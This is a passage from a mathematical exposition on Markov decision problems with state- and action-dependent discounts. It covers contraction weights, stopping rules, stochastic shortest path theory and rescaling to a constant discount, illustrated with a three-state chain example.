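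### The three-state chain with discounted left moves

White's original chain fails this condition, because an agent who goes left from s1 stays there undiscounted. Suppose instead that every left move has discount 0.9. The moves to the right keep their discount of one, and the final move, from s3 back to s1, keeps its discount of zero. The weight solves

w(s1) = 1 + max{w(s2), 0.9 w(s1)},
w(s2) = 1 + max{w(s3), 0.9 w(s1)},
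w(s3) = 1 + max{0, 0.9 w(s2)}.

The solution is w = (21, 20, 19), so T contracts with factor 20/21, or about 0.952. Three states and two actions give only eight deterministic policies, so we can check them all.

| Actions in s1, s2, s3 | Discounted steps from s1 | From s2 | From s3 | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, right | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| right, right, left | 21 | 20 | 19 | 0.949 |
| right, left, right | 20 | 19 | 1 | 0.949 |
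| right, left, left | 20 | 19 | 18.1 | 0.949 |
| left, right, right | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| left, right, left | 10 | 20 | 19 | 0.949 |
| left, left, right | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| left, left, left | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.9 |

Under the policy that attains w, the agent goes right from s1 and then moves back and forth between s2 and s3. A discount of 0.9 applies on every second step, so the policy's spectral radius is the square root of 0.9. Starting from the always-right policy, the improvement procedure finds this policy in two improvements. The step counts go from (3, 2, 1) to (10, 10, 10), where the agent always goes left, and then to (21, 20, 19).

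One application of T may not bring two guesses closer together in the ordinary maximum norm. For example, when every step has reward −1, as before, T maps the guess 0 everywhere to −1 everywhere, and the guess 10 everywhere to (9, 9, 8). The gap is still 10 at s1 and s2. The weighted distance falls from 10/19 to 10/20 because the gap shrinks to 9 at s3, where the weight is smallest.

### How many iterations, and when to stop

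If W is the largest entry of w, then after k applications of T the weighted error is at most (1 − 1/W)^k times its initial value. Since 1 − 1/W is less than e^{−1/W}, it takes at most about W ln(1/δ) applications to reduce the weighted error to δ times its initial value. W therefore has the same role here as 1/(1 − γ) has when the discount is a constant γ.

For the chain, the factor 20/21 guarantees a thousandfold reduction of the weighted error after 142 applications. Guaranteeing the same reduction in the maximum norm takes 144 applications, because we must also account for the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, which is 21/19. Computing the powers of M directly shows that 133 applications are enough, since the largest entry of M^k 1 is 1 for k = 1 and k = 2, drops to 0.9 at k = 3, and is multiplied by 0.9 every two steps after that.

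These counts cover every reward function. With a reward of −1 per step, value iteration from zero reaches the exact answer in four applications: (−1, −1, −1), (−1.9, −1.9, −1), (−2.71, −2, −1) and (−3, −2, −1). It finishes this soon because the best policy completes the task within three steps, whereas w describes a policy that never completes it.

A program must usually decide when to stop without knowing v∗. Sargent and Stachurski give a rule for operators that contract in one step in the maximum norm with modulus β. If v_k is the latest guess, a policy that picks maximising actions for v_k has a value within 2β/(1 − β) times ‖v_k − v_{k−1}‖ of the optimum. Their proof requires only that T and the policy operator contract with the same modulus in the same norm, so the bound also holds in the weighted norm, with β/(1 − β) replaced by W − 1.

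Converting that bound back to ordinary units can be wasteful when the weights differ greatly between states. If they range from 1 to 1,000, the conversion can inflate the bound a thousandfold. We can avoid this by working state by state. Suppose the last update changed no value by more than ε. Then

T(v_{k−1} + ε w) ≤ v_k + ε M w ≤ v_{k−1} + ε + ε (w − 1) = v_{k−1} + ε w.

T thus lowers the guess v_{k−1} + ε w, and because T preserves order, further applications keep lowering it until it reaches v∗. Hence v∗ ≤ v_{k−1} + ε w, and applying T once more gives v∗ ≤ v_k + ε (w − 1). The lower bound follows in the same way, so

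|v∗(s) − v_k(s)| ≤ ε (w(s) − 1) in every state.

The same argument applies to the operator of the policy that takes the maximizing actions from the last update, so that policy's value is also within ε (w(s) − 1) of v_k and at most 2ε (w(s) − 1) below the optimum. If we stop iterating on the chain once no value changes by more than 0.001, the errors at s1, s2 and s3 are at most 0.020, 0.019 and 0.018, and the policy's value at s1 is at most 0.04 below the optimum. With a constant discount, the error bound becomes the usual ε γ/(1 − γ).

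### Three conditions in the literature

Yeh (2024), in *Dynamic Programming with State-Action-Dependent Discounting*, compares three ways to guarantee convergence. One is to require that there are finitely many policies, each with spectral radius below one. Another applies the requirement to the worst-policy operator M. The number (M^k 1)(s) is the largest expected product of k discounts from s when the agent may change policy at every step, and its growth rate, ρ(M), must be below one. The last asks for a single dominating matrix L with ρ(L) < 1 and

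P(s'|s,a) γ(s,a,s') ≤ L(s,s') for every action a.

For finite models, the per-policy and worst-policy conditions are equivalent. If every policy is contractive, then M w ≤ (1 − 1/W) w, so M^k 1 shrinks to zero. Conversely, M^k 1 is at least the expected discount product under any fixed policy, so if M^k 1 shrinks to zero, every policy is contractive. Moreover, ρ(M) equals the largest spectral radius among the policies. If we divide every discount by a number c slightly above that radius, every policy in the rescaled problem is contractive, so the rescaled M has a growth rate below one and ρ(M) < c.

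Requiring the dominating matrix L to have spectral radius below 1 is a much stronger condition. Suppose there are two states, the discount is always 0.9, and the agent can choose to move with certainty to either state from either state. T contracts with factor 0.9 because the discount is constant. But all four entries of L must be 0.9, since some action makes each move certain, so its spectral radius is 1.8. With m such states, it would be 0.9m. L is this large because it treats the agent as going to every state at once, which no policy can do.

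A dominating matrix is still useful when the agent has little influence on the discount. Yeh considers a household that becomes less patient as it consumes more. Its discount is Z_t (1 + c_t)^{−ψ}, where c_t is consumption, ψ is positive and Z_t is an outside process. The second factor never exceeds one, so the discount is at most Z_t whatever the household does, and checking the small matrix for Z is enough. Yeh takes Z from the household-saving model in which the spectral radius is 0.9469, so the condition holds for every consumption plan.

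Yeh also builds a weight for M, but uses the sum of M^k 1 over all k, which differs slightly from w. The theorem starts this sum at k = 1, but it has to start at k = 0, as in the paper's appendix. Each term uses the best policy for its own horizon, so the sum can exceed w. Suppose one action allows a single further step at full weight, while another allows two further steps at weight 0.6 each. The sum is 1 + 1 + 0.6 = 2.6, but no policy achieves more than 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2. M is still a contraction under Yeh's weight, but with a factor closer to one. In the three-state chain, the two weights are equal.

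One of Yeh's proofs for finitely many policies has a gap. It chooses weights that work for each policy, then takes the smallest weight in each state. For the chain, the smallest step counts are (3, 2, 1). Moving left from s3 multiplies the weight of 2 at s2 by 0.9, and the result, 1.8, exceeds the weight of 1 at s3, so T can stretch distances in this norm. Using the largest step counts, (21, 20, 19), as weights does make T a contraction. The proof's conclusion is still correct, and Yeh also derives it from Sargent and Stachurski's results.

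### Perov's principle

The matrix L is too large because it includes where the agent chooses to go. *Perov's Contraction Principle and Dynamic Programming with Stochastic Discounting*, by Alexis Akira Toda, leaves those choices out. Toda splits the state into an outside part i, which follows a finite Markov chain that the agent cannot influence, and a part x that the agent controls. The outside part moves from i to j with probability p_ij, and the discount for that move is β_ij. The controlled part x can take values in any set, finite or infinite, as long as rewards are bounded.

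The distance between two guesses is then a vector with one entry for each outside state. Entry i is the largest gap between the guesses over all values of x, with i held fixed. Let B be the matrix with entries p_ij β_ij. Raising a guess by a constant c_j in each outside state j raises its update by exactly Σ_j p_ij β_ij c_j in outside state i, whichever action is best, because the agent's action affects only x. Since T also preserves order, this implies

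d(T u, T v) ≤ B d(u, v).

David Blackwell used the same two properties, order preservation and the effect of adding a constant, to recognise ordinary contractions. Toda extends Blackwell's test to vectors of constants.

By Perov's theorem, if ρ(B) < 1, then T has exactly one fixed point and iteration converges to it from every initial guess. The proof follows Banach's. The distance between successive iterates after k steps is at most B^k d(v_1, v_0). Summing these bounds from the k-th step onward shows that any two later iterates differ by at most B^k (I − B)^{-1} d(v_1, v_0). Because B^k tends to zero, the sequence converges.

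The example with a free choice between two states has only one outside state, so B is the single number 0.9 and the spurious 1.8 never arises.

Suppose a firm faces a high-interest regime with discount 0.9 and a low-interest regime with discount one, and each regime persists with probability 0.8. The rows of B are (0.72, 0.18) and (0.2, 0.8), and ρ(B) is about 0.954. The weight (I − B)^{-1} 1 = (19, 24) depends only on the regime, so T contracts with factor 23/24 in the weighted norm, regardless of how many stock levels or prices the firm can choose from.

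The method fails if the agent's actions affect the regime or its discount. Each entry of B must then account for the worst action for that transition, which requires the dominating matrix again.

### Two tests for a known model

When actions do affect the discount, checking each policy separately is impractical. A model with 20 states and two actions already has more than a million deterministic policies. A linear programme can search for w directly:

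minimise Σ w(s), subject to w(s) ≥ 0 and w(s) ≥ 1 + Σ P(s'|s,a) γ(s,a,s') w(s') for every state s and action a.

The programme has n variables and one main constraint for each state–action pair. If some w' satisfies the constraints, then every entry of w' is at least one and M w' ≤ w' − 1, so T contracts in the norm weighted by w' and every policy is contractive. Conversely, if every policy is contractive, then w satisfies the constraints. It is also the smallest solution in every state, because repeatedly applying h ↦ 1 + M h to any other solution w' lowers it towards w. The programme therefore returns w if every policy is contractive and has no solution otherwise.

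This is the standard linear programme for the optimal value with every reward set to one. Bertsekas states the programme for costs. He also proves that if every step has a strictly positive cost, a noncontractive policy has infinite total cost from at least one state, so no finite weight can exist for that policy.

The condition w(s) ≥ 0 matters only if some discounts exceed one. For example, with a single state and a discount of 1.2, the main constraint is w ≥ 1 + 1.2w, which w = −5 satisfies even though the policy isn't contractive.

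A similar programme can reduce the contraction factor. For a fixed target λ, its constraints are w(s) ≥ 1 and λ w(s) ≥ Σ P(s'|s,a) γ(s,a,s') w(s') for every state and action. Solving it repeatedly while narrowing the range of λ brings the factor as close to ρ(M) as desired. For the chain, weights in the proportions 1.054, 1 and 0.949 attain the limit, 0.949.

If no discount exceeds one, a search through the possible transitions is enough to determine whether choosing the best action preserves convergence, without any arithmetic. Let S₀ be the set of all states. Let S_{k+1} contain every state with an action whose possible transitions all have discount one and lead into S_k. From a state in S_k, the agent can guarantee k undiscounted steps. The sets shrink until they stop changing.

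If some states remain, the agent can take the qualifying actions forever. These state–action pairs form a closed set without discounting, so a policy that uses them has ρ = 1. If no states remain, every policy is contractive, because a noncontractive policy would have a closed set of undiscounted states, which would never be removed. The search can run in time proportional to the number of possible transitions if the program keeps a list, for each state, of the pairs that lead to it.

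For the chain with discounted left moves, S₁ = {s1, s2}, S₂ = {s1} and S₃ is empty. In White's original chain, going left is undiscounted, so all three states remain and the test fails.

The search also finds the smallest k for which T^k is a contraction in the ordinary maximum norm. A state s belongs to S_k exactly when (M^k 1)(s) = 1, so T^k becomes a contraction as soon as S_k is empty, which happens at k = 3 for the chain. Each round before the last removes at least one state, so if any power of T is a contraction, T^n is too, as in Azimzadeh's result for a single policy.

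The search uses only which transitions are possible and which have discount one, so rough probability estimates are good enough if they are zero exactly where the true probabilities are zero. The linear programme requires the actual probabilities and discounts, but it also works for discounts above one and gives the weight needed for the iteration counts and stopping rule.

### Infinite state and action spaces

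With infinitely many actions, a finite w may not exist even if every policy is contractive. Consider a single state with actions numbered 1, 2, 3, ..., where action m returns to the state with discount 1 − 1/m. The stationary policy that always takes action m is contractive, and its expected number of discounted steps is m. Since m has no upper limit, no finite w exists.

With infinitely many states, there can be no single convergence rate that holds for every state, even without a choice of actions. If state i always returns to itself with discount 1 − 1/i, then w(i) = i, and the factor 1 − 1/w(i) approaches one as i grows. Iteration still converges in each state, but more slowly for larger i.

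Yeh rules out both examples by requiring ρ(M) < 1, with suprema in place of maxima. The states and actions may then form continuous sets, such as intervals, but a best action must also exist and T must map bounded continuous functions to bounded continuous functions. To guarantee both, Yeh assumes that the set of available actions is compact and varies continuously with the state, that rewards are bounded and continuous, and that expected discounted continuation values vary continuously with the state and action. Under these assumptions, T contracts in a weighted norm, and v∗ is the only bounded continuous solution of the Bellman equation.

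Yeh proves a converse on compact state spaces under further concavity assumptions. Suppose the reward f is positive and depends only on the state, and the Bellman equation has a positive, bounded solution v. Then M v = v − f ≤ (1 − min f/max v) v, so ρ(M) is below one.

When rewards are unbounded, discounting must outpace their growth. In Yeh's example, a saver's utility rises at most in proportion to wealth, and wealth earns a random gross return R, drawn independently each period. The condition is that, for some m, the expected product of m discount factors, multiplied by (E R)^m, is below one from every starting state. Discount factors low enough for bounded rewards can fail this condition if savings grow quickly.

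Jasso-Fuentes, Menaldi and Prieto-Rumeau (2020), in *Discrete-Time Control with Non-Constant Discount Factor*, let the discount approach or equal one on general state spaces and don't rely on a contraction. They use a discount of one for instantaneous transitions and a discount of zero for stopping. They assume that no reward is positive, so when value iteration starts from zero, the iterates never increase. Under continuity and compactness conditions, they converge to v∗ whenever v∗ is finite. This argument gives no rate of convergence. It shows that v∗ is the largest solution of the Bellman equation that is nowhere positive, but not that it is the only solution.

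To guarantee that v∗ is finite, Jasso-Fuentes and colleagues need only one policy that meets two conditions. Its cost per step must be at most some constant c, and the process must regularly return to low-discount states, where the discount is at most some fixed β < 1. From any other state, the process must be in a low-discount state n steps later with probability at least p, for some fixed n and p > 0. (Their formal condition, that the high-discount states form a "small set", is slightly stronger.) Each stay among the high-discount states then lasts at most n/p steps on average. Visits to low-discount states have a total discounted weight of at most 1/(1 − β), since each visit multiplies the weight of all later costs by β or less. The expected total cost is therefore at most c (1 + n/p)/(1 − β).

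They control the other policies by requiring any step whose discount is within some δ of one to cost at least a fixed amount c₀ > 0. Under any policy with a finite expected cost, the product of the discounts then tends to zero with probability one. If the product stayed above some positive level, only finitely many steps could have a discount below 1 − δ. Every later step would cost at least c₀, weighted by at least that positive level, so the total would be infinite.

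## How are variable discounts related to stochastic shortest path problems?

Jasso-Fuentes and colleagues require only that some policy has a finite cost and that nearly undiscounted steps have high costs. When the state and action sets are finite, similar conditions also guarantee that the Bellman equation has a unique solution and that value iteration converges to it from every starting guess. The proof comes from the theory of stochastic shortest path problems, in which the agent collects undiscounted rewards until it reaches a final state, where it stays forever and receives nothing. Every problem whose discounts are at most one can be written in this form.

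### Discounting as a chance of ending

Suppose action a takes the process from s to s'. Instead of multiplying all later rewards by γ(s,a,s'), let the process continue from s' with probability γ(s,a,s') and otherwise move to the final state. The new probability of going from s to s' is P(s'|s,a) γ(s,a,s'), and the probability of ending after taking a in s is the remainder,

1 − Σ P(s'|s,a) γ(s,a,s').

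The agent receives the reward for the step in either case. A discount of 0.9 becomes a 10% chance that the process ends, and a discount of zero ends it for certain.

If we fix the value of the final state at zero, the new problem has the same policy operators and Bellman operator as the old one, because probabilities and discounts enter them only as products. Under a policy π, the process that starts in s is in state s' after k steps with probability P_γ^k(s,s'), so the expected undiscounted total is Σ P_γ^k r_π, which is also the expected return in the old problem.

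*Course Notes On Dynamic Optimization* (Russo, 2023) proves that discounting by a constant γ is equivalent to random termination, where the process is still running after k steps with probability γ^k. *Dynamic Programming* and most of the literature treat the constant as a time preference or an interest rate, but some environments do end at random. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that a constant may be inaccurate in those environments, because the chance of ending can depend on the state or action. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022), for example, the chance that an episode is terminated depends on the agent's accumulated costs. Adding those costs to the state gives a state-dependent discount equal to one minus the chance of termination.

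The two returns have the same mean, but their spreads can differ greatly. Suppose a single state gives a reward of 1 per step with discount 0.9. The discounted return is always 10. If the process instead ends with probability 0.1 after each step, the return is the number of steps it lasts, which has mean 10 and a standard deviation of about 9.5, and equals 1 in one run out of ten.

To compare the variances in general, run the original process and decide separately after each transition whether it would have ended there. Given the whole path, the process is still running after k steps with probability γ_1 γ_2 ⋯ γ_k. Averaging the undiscounted total over the random end therefore gives the discounted return G of that path, and the law of total variance says that

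variance of the undiscounted total = Var(G) + average variance due to the random end, given the path.

So ending the process at random never lowers the variance. The variance stays the same if every discount is zero or one, as in White's original chain, because the path then determines when the process ends.

The gap between the two variances equals the value the policy would have if the reward for each transition were γ(1 − γ) times the mean square of the discounted return from the next state. In the single-state example, this reward is 0.09 × 100 = 9 per step, so the gap is 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90.

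An agent that maximises its expected return can treat discounting and random termination as equivalent, but a risk-averse agent cannot. Suppose a certain payment of 10 and an endless stream of ones both have a discounted return of exactly 10. If a matching chance of termination replaces the discount, the stream's return still has mean 10 but now varies, while the certain payment has no variance.

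### Contractive policies are the proper ones

A policy is proper if it reaches the final state with probability one from every state, and improper otherwise. The probability that the process is still running k steps after starting from state s is (P_γ^k 1)(s), the row sum used to define eventual discounting. These row sums tend to zero for every s if and only if the policy is proper, which is equivalent to ρ(P_γ) < 1. For discounts of at most one, the contractive policies are therefore exactly the proper policies.

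The graph test for a fixed policy is now whether every state has a route to the final state. If so, there is some p > 0 such that the process ends within n steps with probability at least p from any of the n original states, so its expected duration is at most n/p.

Francis-Staite (2022), in *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments*, uses a different argument for the spectral radius. She arranges the transition matrix into blocks of states that can all reach one another. If a block has an eigenvalue of absolute value one, the process never leaves that set of states, and a proper policy cannot have such a set.

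### The Bertsekas–Tsitsiklis theorem

According to the survey in Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991), *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, the study of these problems began in 1962, when Eaton and Zadeh asked how to intercept a randomly moving target in the least expected time. They took the positions of the pursuer and the target together as the state, which turned the moving target into a fixed destination. They also introduced proper policies and, assuming finitely many actions and a positive cost on every step, showed that the Bellman equation has a unique solution and that value iteration converges.

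Later authors relaxed different parts of this setting. Veinott published Hoffman's proof that the Bellman operator is a contraction if every policy is proper. Whittle obtained similar results for infinite state and action sets with a uniform bound on the expected time to termination, and called the subject transient programming. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis allowed costs of either sign and some improper policies, and named the problem the stochastic shortest path problem.

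For finite state and action sets, their theorem needs two conditions, which *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (2026) restates for rewards:

1. At least one proper policy exists.
2. Every improper policy has value minus infinity from at least one state.

In a deterministic problem, the agent moves along the arrows of a graph. A proper policy then exists exactly when every node has a path to the destination. The condition on improper policies means that every cycle that avoids the destination has a negative total reward, or equivalently a positive length.

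With random transitions, the average reward per step replaces the length of a cycle. An improper policy has a closed, undiscounted set of original states in which every state can reach every other. The condition on improper policies holds exactly when every such set that a policy can create has a negative average reward. If a set had an average reward of zero or more, we could keep the policy's actions inside the set and follow a proper policy elsewhere. The combined policy would be improper, but its value would not be minus infinity from any state, so the condition would fail. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis use the main step of this argument in their proof.

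Under these conditions, v∗ is finite and is the only solution of the Bellman equation that assigns zero to the final state. Value iteration converges to v∗ from every starting guess. A stationary policy is optimal exactly when it picks maximising actions for v∗, and at least one optimal policy is proper. Policy iteration finds such a policy in finitely many steps if it starts from a proper one.

White's original three-state chain satisfies both conditions, because always going right is proper and every step has reward −1. Value iteration therefore converges to (−3, −2, −1), even though the chain fails the earlier test for a contraction. It reaches these values in three applications of T when the starting guess is 0 everywhere or −10 everywhere. Starting from 10 everywhere takes 13 applications, because the guess first falls by one per application until it reaches zero, and starting from 1,000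 everywhere takes 1,003.

### How the proof avoids a contraction

The proof relies on preservation of order and one fact about policies. Suppose some guess v satisfies v ≤ T_π v in every state. Then π is proper, and v ≤ v_π. To see this, apply T_π repeatedly:

v ≤ T_π^k v = P_γ^k v + r_π + P_γ r_π + … + P_γ^{k−1} r_π.

The rows of P_γ^k sum to at most one, so P_γ^k v stays bounded. If π were improper, the sum of rewards from some state would tend to minus infinity and eventually violate the inequality. So π is proper, P_γ^k v tends to zero, and the sum converges to v_π.

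The Bellman equation has at most one solution. Let v and v' be solutions, and let π and π' be policies that choose maximising actions for them. Then v = T_π v and v' = T_π' v', so both policies are proper, and v and v' are their values. Since v = T v ≥ T_π' v, applying T_π' repeatedly gives v ≥ v'. Swapping the two solutions gives v' ≥ v, so v = v'.

To find a solution of T v = v, start from a proper policy π₀ with value v₀, and let π₁ pick maximising actions for v₀. Since T_π₁ v₀ = T v₀ ≥ v₀, the new policy is also proper, and its value is at least T v₀. Repeating this step produces proper policies whose values never decrease. Since there are finitely many policies, the values eventually stop changing, at which point T v = v. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis also allow infinite action sets, which requires a long extra argument about limits of proper policies.

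It remains to show that value iteration converges. Let v̄ be the solution, let π be a proper policy that attains it, and let N(s) be the expected number of steps to the end from s under π. For any δ > 0,

T(v̄ + δ) ≤ v̄ + δ, and T(v̄ − δN) ≥ v̄ − δN + δ.

Iteration from v̄ + δ therefore moves downwards and stays above v̄, while iteration from v̄ − δN moves upwards and stays below it. Both sequences converge, and their limits are fixed points because T is continuous. Since v̄ is the only fixed point, both limits equal v̄. Every N(s) is at least one, so any starting guess lies between v̄ − δN and v̄ + δ for a large enough δ. Its iterates stay between the two sequences and so also converge to v̄.

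v̄ is also the optimal value. Applying the operators of any sequence of policies to the guess 0 never gives a larger result than applying T the same number of times. In the limit, then, no policy does better than v̄, even if it changes its rule from step to step.

Whether the action set is finite can matter even if every policy is proper. In an example by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, restated for rewards, the agent chooses a number u with 0 < u ≤ 1, receives u, and ends with probability u. Every stationary policy ends after 1/u steps on average, so its expected total reward is 1. Yet every number v ≥ 1 solves the Bellman equation, because the agent can choose u so small that both the reward and the chance of ending are negligible. Value iteration started at 5 therefore stays at 5. Their theorem excludes this example because it requires a compact action set. Making the set compact would mean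 adding u = 0, but always choosing 0 is improper and has value zero, which violates the theorem's condition on improper policies.

### When every policy is proper

If every policy is proper, the previous section's result applies, and T contracts with factor 1 − 1/W in the norm weighted by w. Here w(s) is the longest expected time to the end from state s under any policy, and W is the maximum of w(s) over all states. If the problem always ends within N periods, this gives a factor of 1 − 1/N.

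Russo finds it unsatisfying that the rate this result guarantees depends on the slowest policy from the worst starting state, even though a sensible policy may finish quickly and rarely visit the worst states.

A cruder proof avoids these expected times. Francis-Staite adapts it from Tseng. Level 1 contains the states in which every action has some chance of leading directly to the final state. Level 2 contains the remaining states in which every action has some chance of leading to level 1 or the final state, and so on up to some highest level r. Let η be the smallest positive transition probability. If a state at level q has weight 1 − η^{2q}, then T contracts with factor

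(1 − η^{2r−1})/(1 − η^{2r}).

For the three-state chain with discounted left moves, s3, s2 and s1 are on levels 1, 2 and 3, and η is 0.1. These levels give a contraction factor of about 0.999991, while the longest expected times give 20/21. The levels can therefore be used to prove that a contraction exists, but they give a poor estimate of its speed.

### A one-state problem with a small cost of staying

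An improper policy can make value iteration arbitrarily slow, even under the Bertsekas–Tsitsiklis conditions. Suppose that in a single state the agent may stay for a reward of −c, with c > 0, or exit to the final state for a reward of −1. Staying has discount one. The Bellman operator is

T v = max{−c + v, −1}.

The only fixed point is −1, because v = v − c has no solution. Exiting is proper, and staying forever has value minus infinity, so the theorem applies. Value iteration from zero gives −c, −2c, −3c, until it reaches −1 after 1/c applications, rounded up. It takes 10 applications for c = 0.1, 1,000 for c = 0.001, and a million for c = 10⁻⁶.

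Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis show that T need not be a contraction in any norm, using the same example with costs of 1 for staying and 2 for exiting. Two guesses above −1 + c stay the same distance apart after one application of T. Two guesses above −1 + kc stay the same distance apart for k applications, so T is not a multi-step contraction either.

The usual stopping rule also fails. If c = 0.001 and the program stops once no value changes by more than 0.01, it stops after one application with the guess −0.001, which is off by 0.999. The maximising action for this guess is to stay, since −0.002 is greater than −1, so the program returns the policy of always staying, whose value is minus infinity.

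Adding an artificial discount does not remove the difficulty. If staying has discount γ < 1, staying forever is worth −c/(1 − γ), and the agent prefers it to exiting unless 1 − γ is at most c. With c = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, staying forever is worth −0.1, so the optimal policy never exits. Exiting is optimal only if γ is at least 1 − c, so the contraction factor is also at least 1 − c, and the bound on the number of iterations again grows like 1/c.

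The slow part of value iteration comes from guesses that are too high. If π is an optimal proper policy, then

v∗ − T v ≤ T_π v∗ − T_π v = P_γ (v∗ − v).

Repeating this shows that iteration from an initial guess below v∗ converges at least as fast as the powers of the optimal policy's matrix shrink. In the one-state problem, any guess below −1 reaches the answer in one application of the Bellman operator. *Label-setting methods for Multimode Stochastic Shortest Path problems on graphs* (2007) gives a limit of one iteration per node for deterministic shortest paths, but the one-state problem exceeds that limit from a guess of zero. The limit holds for guesses at or below v∗, because the best path visits each node at most once.

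For guesses that are too high, a minimum cost per step bounds the number of iterations needed to halve the error. Suppose every step has an expected reward of at most −c, let V be the largest absolute value of v∗ in any state, and start from zero. The iterates decrease and stay above v∗. If v is one of them, the actions that produce T^k v have an expected cost of at most V over k steps. The process therefore runs for at most V/c of those steps on average, so the probability that it is still running after k steps is at most V/(ck). Once k reaches 2V/c, this probability is at most one-half, so value iteration from zero at least halves the error every 2V/c applications of T, rounded up. In the one-state problem, V is 1 and the bound grows like 1/c, as it must.

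Convergence also eventually becomes geometric, whatever the signs of the rewards. Once a guess is close enough to v∗, every maximising action is optimal. Every policy made of optimal actions satisfies v∗ = T_π v∗ and is therefore proper, so T contracts from then on. But reaching this point can take arbitrarily many applications of T, and a program can't detect it without v∗.

### Hansen's error bounds

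*Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Hansen, 2012) gives a safe stopping rule for many of these problems, starting from a bound by Bertsekas. Let ε be the largest change that one application of T makes to a guess v. The error of v at state s is at most ε times the expected number of steps from s to the end, under either an optimal policy or the policy that picks maximising actions for v, whichever takes longer. In the one-state problem, the policy from the early iterates never reaches the end, so the bound is infinite.

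Hansen's remedy is to start from the value of a proper policy. Such a guess satisfies v ≤ T v, and every later iterate does too. By the fact behind the Bertsekas–Tsitsiklis proof, the policies that pick maximising actions are then all proper and at least as good as the guess. Moreover, if π is optimal, then T_π v ≤ T v ≤ v + ε. Applying T_π repeatedly gives

0 ≤ v∗(s) − v(s) ≤ ε N(s),

where N(s) is the expected number of steps to the end under π. The maximising policy's value lies between v and v∗, so its shortfall obeys the same bound.

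An initial proper policy is easy to find. Hansen shows that the policy that chooses actions uniformly at random is proper whenever any proper policy exists, because over any finite number of steps the random choices have some chance of matching the proper policy's actions.

To bound N(s) without knowing an optimal policy, Hansen uses the costs. Suppose every move into the final state costs at least a, and every other move costs at least b > 0. A policy that takes N steps on average then costs at least a + b(N − 1). Since an optimal policy costs at most −v(s),

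N(s) ≤ 1 + (−v(s) − a)/b.

In the one-state problem, the random policy has value −1 − c. Applying T once changes this value by c, and the formula gives N ≤ 2, so the error is at most 2c. The actual error is c. Starting from a guess of zero, T also changed the value by c, but the error was 1.

Hansen tested the method on a textbook grid of 11 squares, where each move has a reward of −0.04 and two exit squares have rewards of +1 and −1. The random policy's lowest value was −1.603, which gave an upper bound of 66 steps. After one round of value iteration, the error bound was 62, too large to be useful when no reward exceeds 1. After 12 rounds, the error bound had fallen to 0.44 and the step bound to 17. The lowest value was then 0.358, compared with 0.388 at the optimum, so the error bound was still about 15 times the gap in that value. Policy iteration reduced the error bound to 0.30 after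 three rounds and to zero after four.

If some moves are free or pay a positive reward, the costs no longer limit the number of steps. Hansen can still compute a number m such that every policy at least as good as the current guess has some chance of ending within m steps. He bounds that chance from below by multiplying the smallest positive transition probabilities. For m = 10 and a smallest probability of 0.1, the resulting upper bound on the expected number of steps is 10¹¹. Hansen considers such bounds much too loose to be practical.

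### Rescaling to a constant discount

If every policy is contractive, we can convert the problem into an ordinary one with a constant discount by dividing each guess at the values by w. This turns the weighted maximum norm into the plain one, so the rescaled Bellman operator contracts in the maximum norm.

Feinberg and Huang (2015), in *On the Reduction of Total-Cost and Average-Cost MDPs to Discounted MDPs*, construct the new problem explicitly. They call the method the Hoffman–Veinott transformation, after its originators. Assume W > 1, and set β = 1 − 1/W. The new rewards and transition probabilities are

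r̃(s,a) = r(s,a)/w(s),
P̃(s'|s,a) = P(s'|s,a) γ(s,a,s') w(s') / (β w(s)).

Any remaining probability leads to a final state without reward. These are valid probabilities because the equation for w gives

Σ P(s'|s,a) γ(s,a,s') w(s') ≤ w(s) − 1 ≤ β w(s).

If every transition in the new problem has the discount β, the factor β cancels from the Bellman equation, and multiplying the equation by w(s) recovers the original one. A policy with value ṽ in the new problem therefore has value v(s) = w(s) ṽ(s) in the original, and the same actions are optimal in both. If W = 1, the process always ends after one step, so the agent only needs to choose the action with the largest immediate reward.

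For the chain with discounted left moves, w is (21, 20, 19) and β is 20/21. The table shows the rescaled problem.

| State and action | Next state | Original discount | New probability of that move | New probability of ending | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, right | s2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.048 |
| s1, left | s1 | 0.9 | 0.945 | 0.055 | −0.048 |
| s2, right | s3 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.002 | −0.050 |
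| s2, left | s1 | 0.9 | 0.992 | 0.008 | −0.050 |
| s3, right | s1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.053 |
| s3, left | s2 | 0.9 | 0.995 | 0.005 | −0.053 |

The optimal values are −1/7, −1/10 and −1/19. Multiplying them by 21, 20 and 19 gives −3, −2 and −1 again.

The survival reading removes the discount and puts the chance of ending into the transitions. Rescaling then puts a constant discount back by changing the probabilities and rewards. As a result, any finite problem with variable discounts in which every policy is contractive is equivalent, for expected returns, to a problem with a constant discount and one extra state.

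Feinberg and Huang allow any weight that satisfies the constraints of the earlier linear programme for w, not only the exact w, and any constant discount from 1 − 1/max w up to, but not including, one. Their results also cover infinite state spaces under extra conditions. *Reduction of total-cost and average-cost MDPs with weakly continuous transition probabilities* (2017) extends the method to models whose transition probabilities satisfy a weaker form of continuity.

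Akian and Gaubert (2013), in *Policy iteration for perfect information stochastic mean payoff games*, study the same kind of rescaling for two-player games, which include decision problems as the one-player case. They show that rescaling doesn't change the sequence of policies that policy iteration produces. Bounds on the number of iterations for constant discounts therefore apply to the original problem, even if the weights are never computed.

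If the largest spectral radius λ is below 1, their bound on the number of policy iteration rounds is (m − n)(1 + ⌊log(1 − λ)/log λ⌋), where m is the number of state–action pairs and n is the number of states. The contraction factor can approach λ with suitable weights. For the earlier model with 20 states and two actions, the bound is 440 rounds if λ is 0.9, far fewer than the number of policies. For the three-state chain, the bound is 171 rounds, although there are only eight policies.

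Rescaling cannot help with the one-state problem, because the policy of staying never terminates and no finite weight exists. Forbidding the agent to stay would make every policy proper and restore the contraction. But in larger problems, finding which actions are safe to forbid may require solving much of the original problem.

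## What happens when a policy can avoid discounting for ever?

In the one-state problem, the cost c of staying makes it infinitely bad never to exit. If c = 0, the agent can stay for ever at no cost. Exiting still has reward −1, so the Bellman operator is

T v = max{v, −1}.

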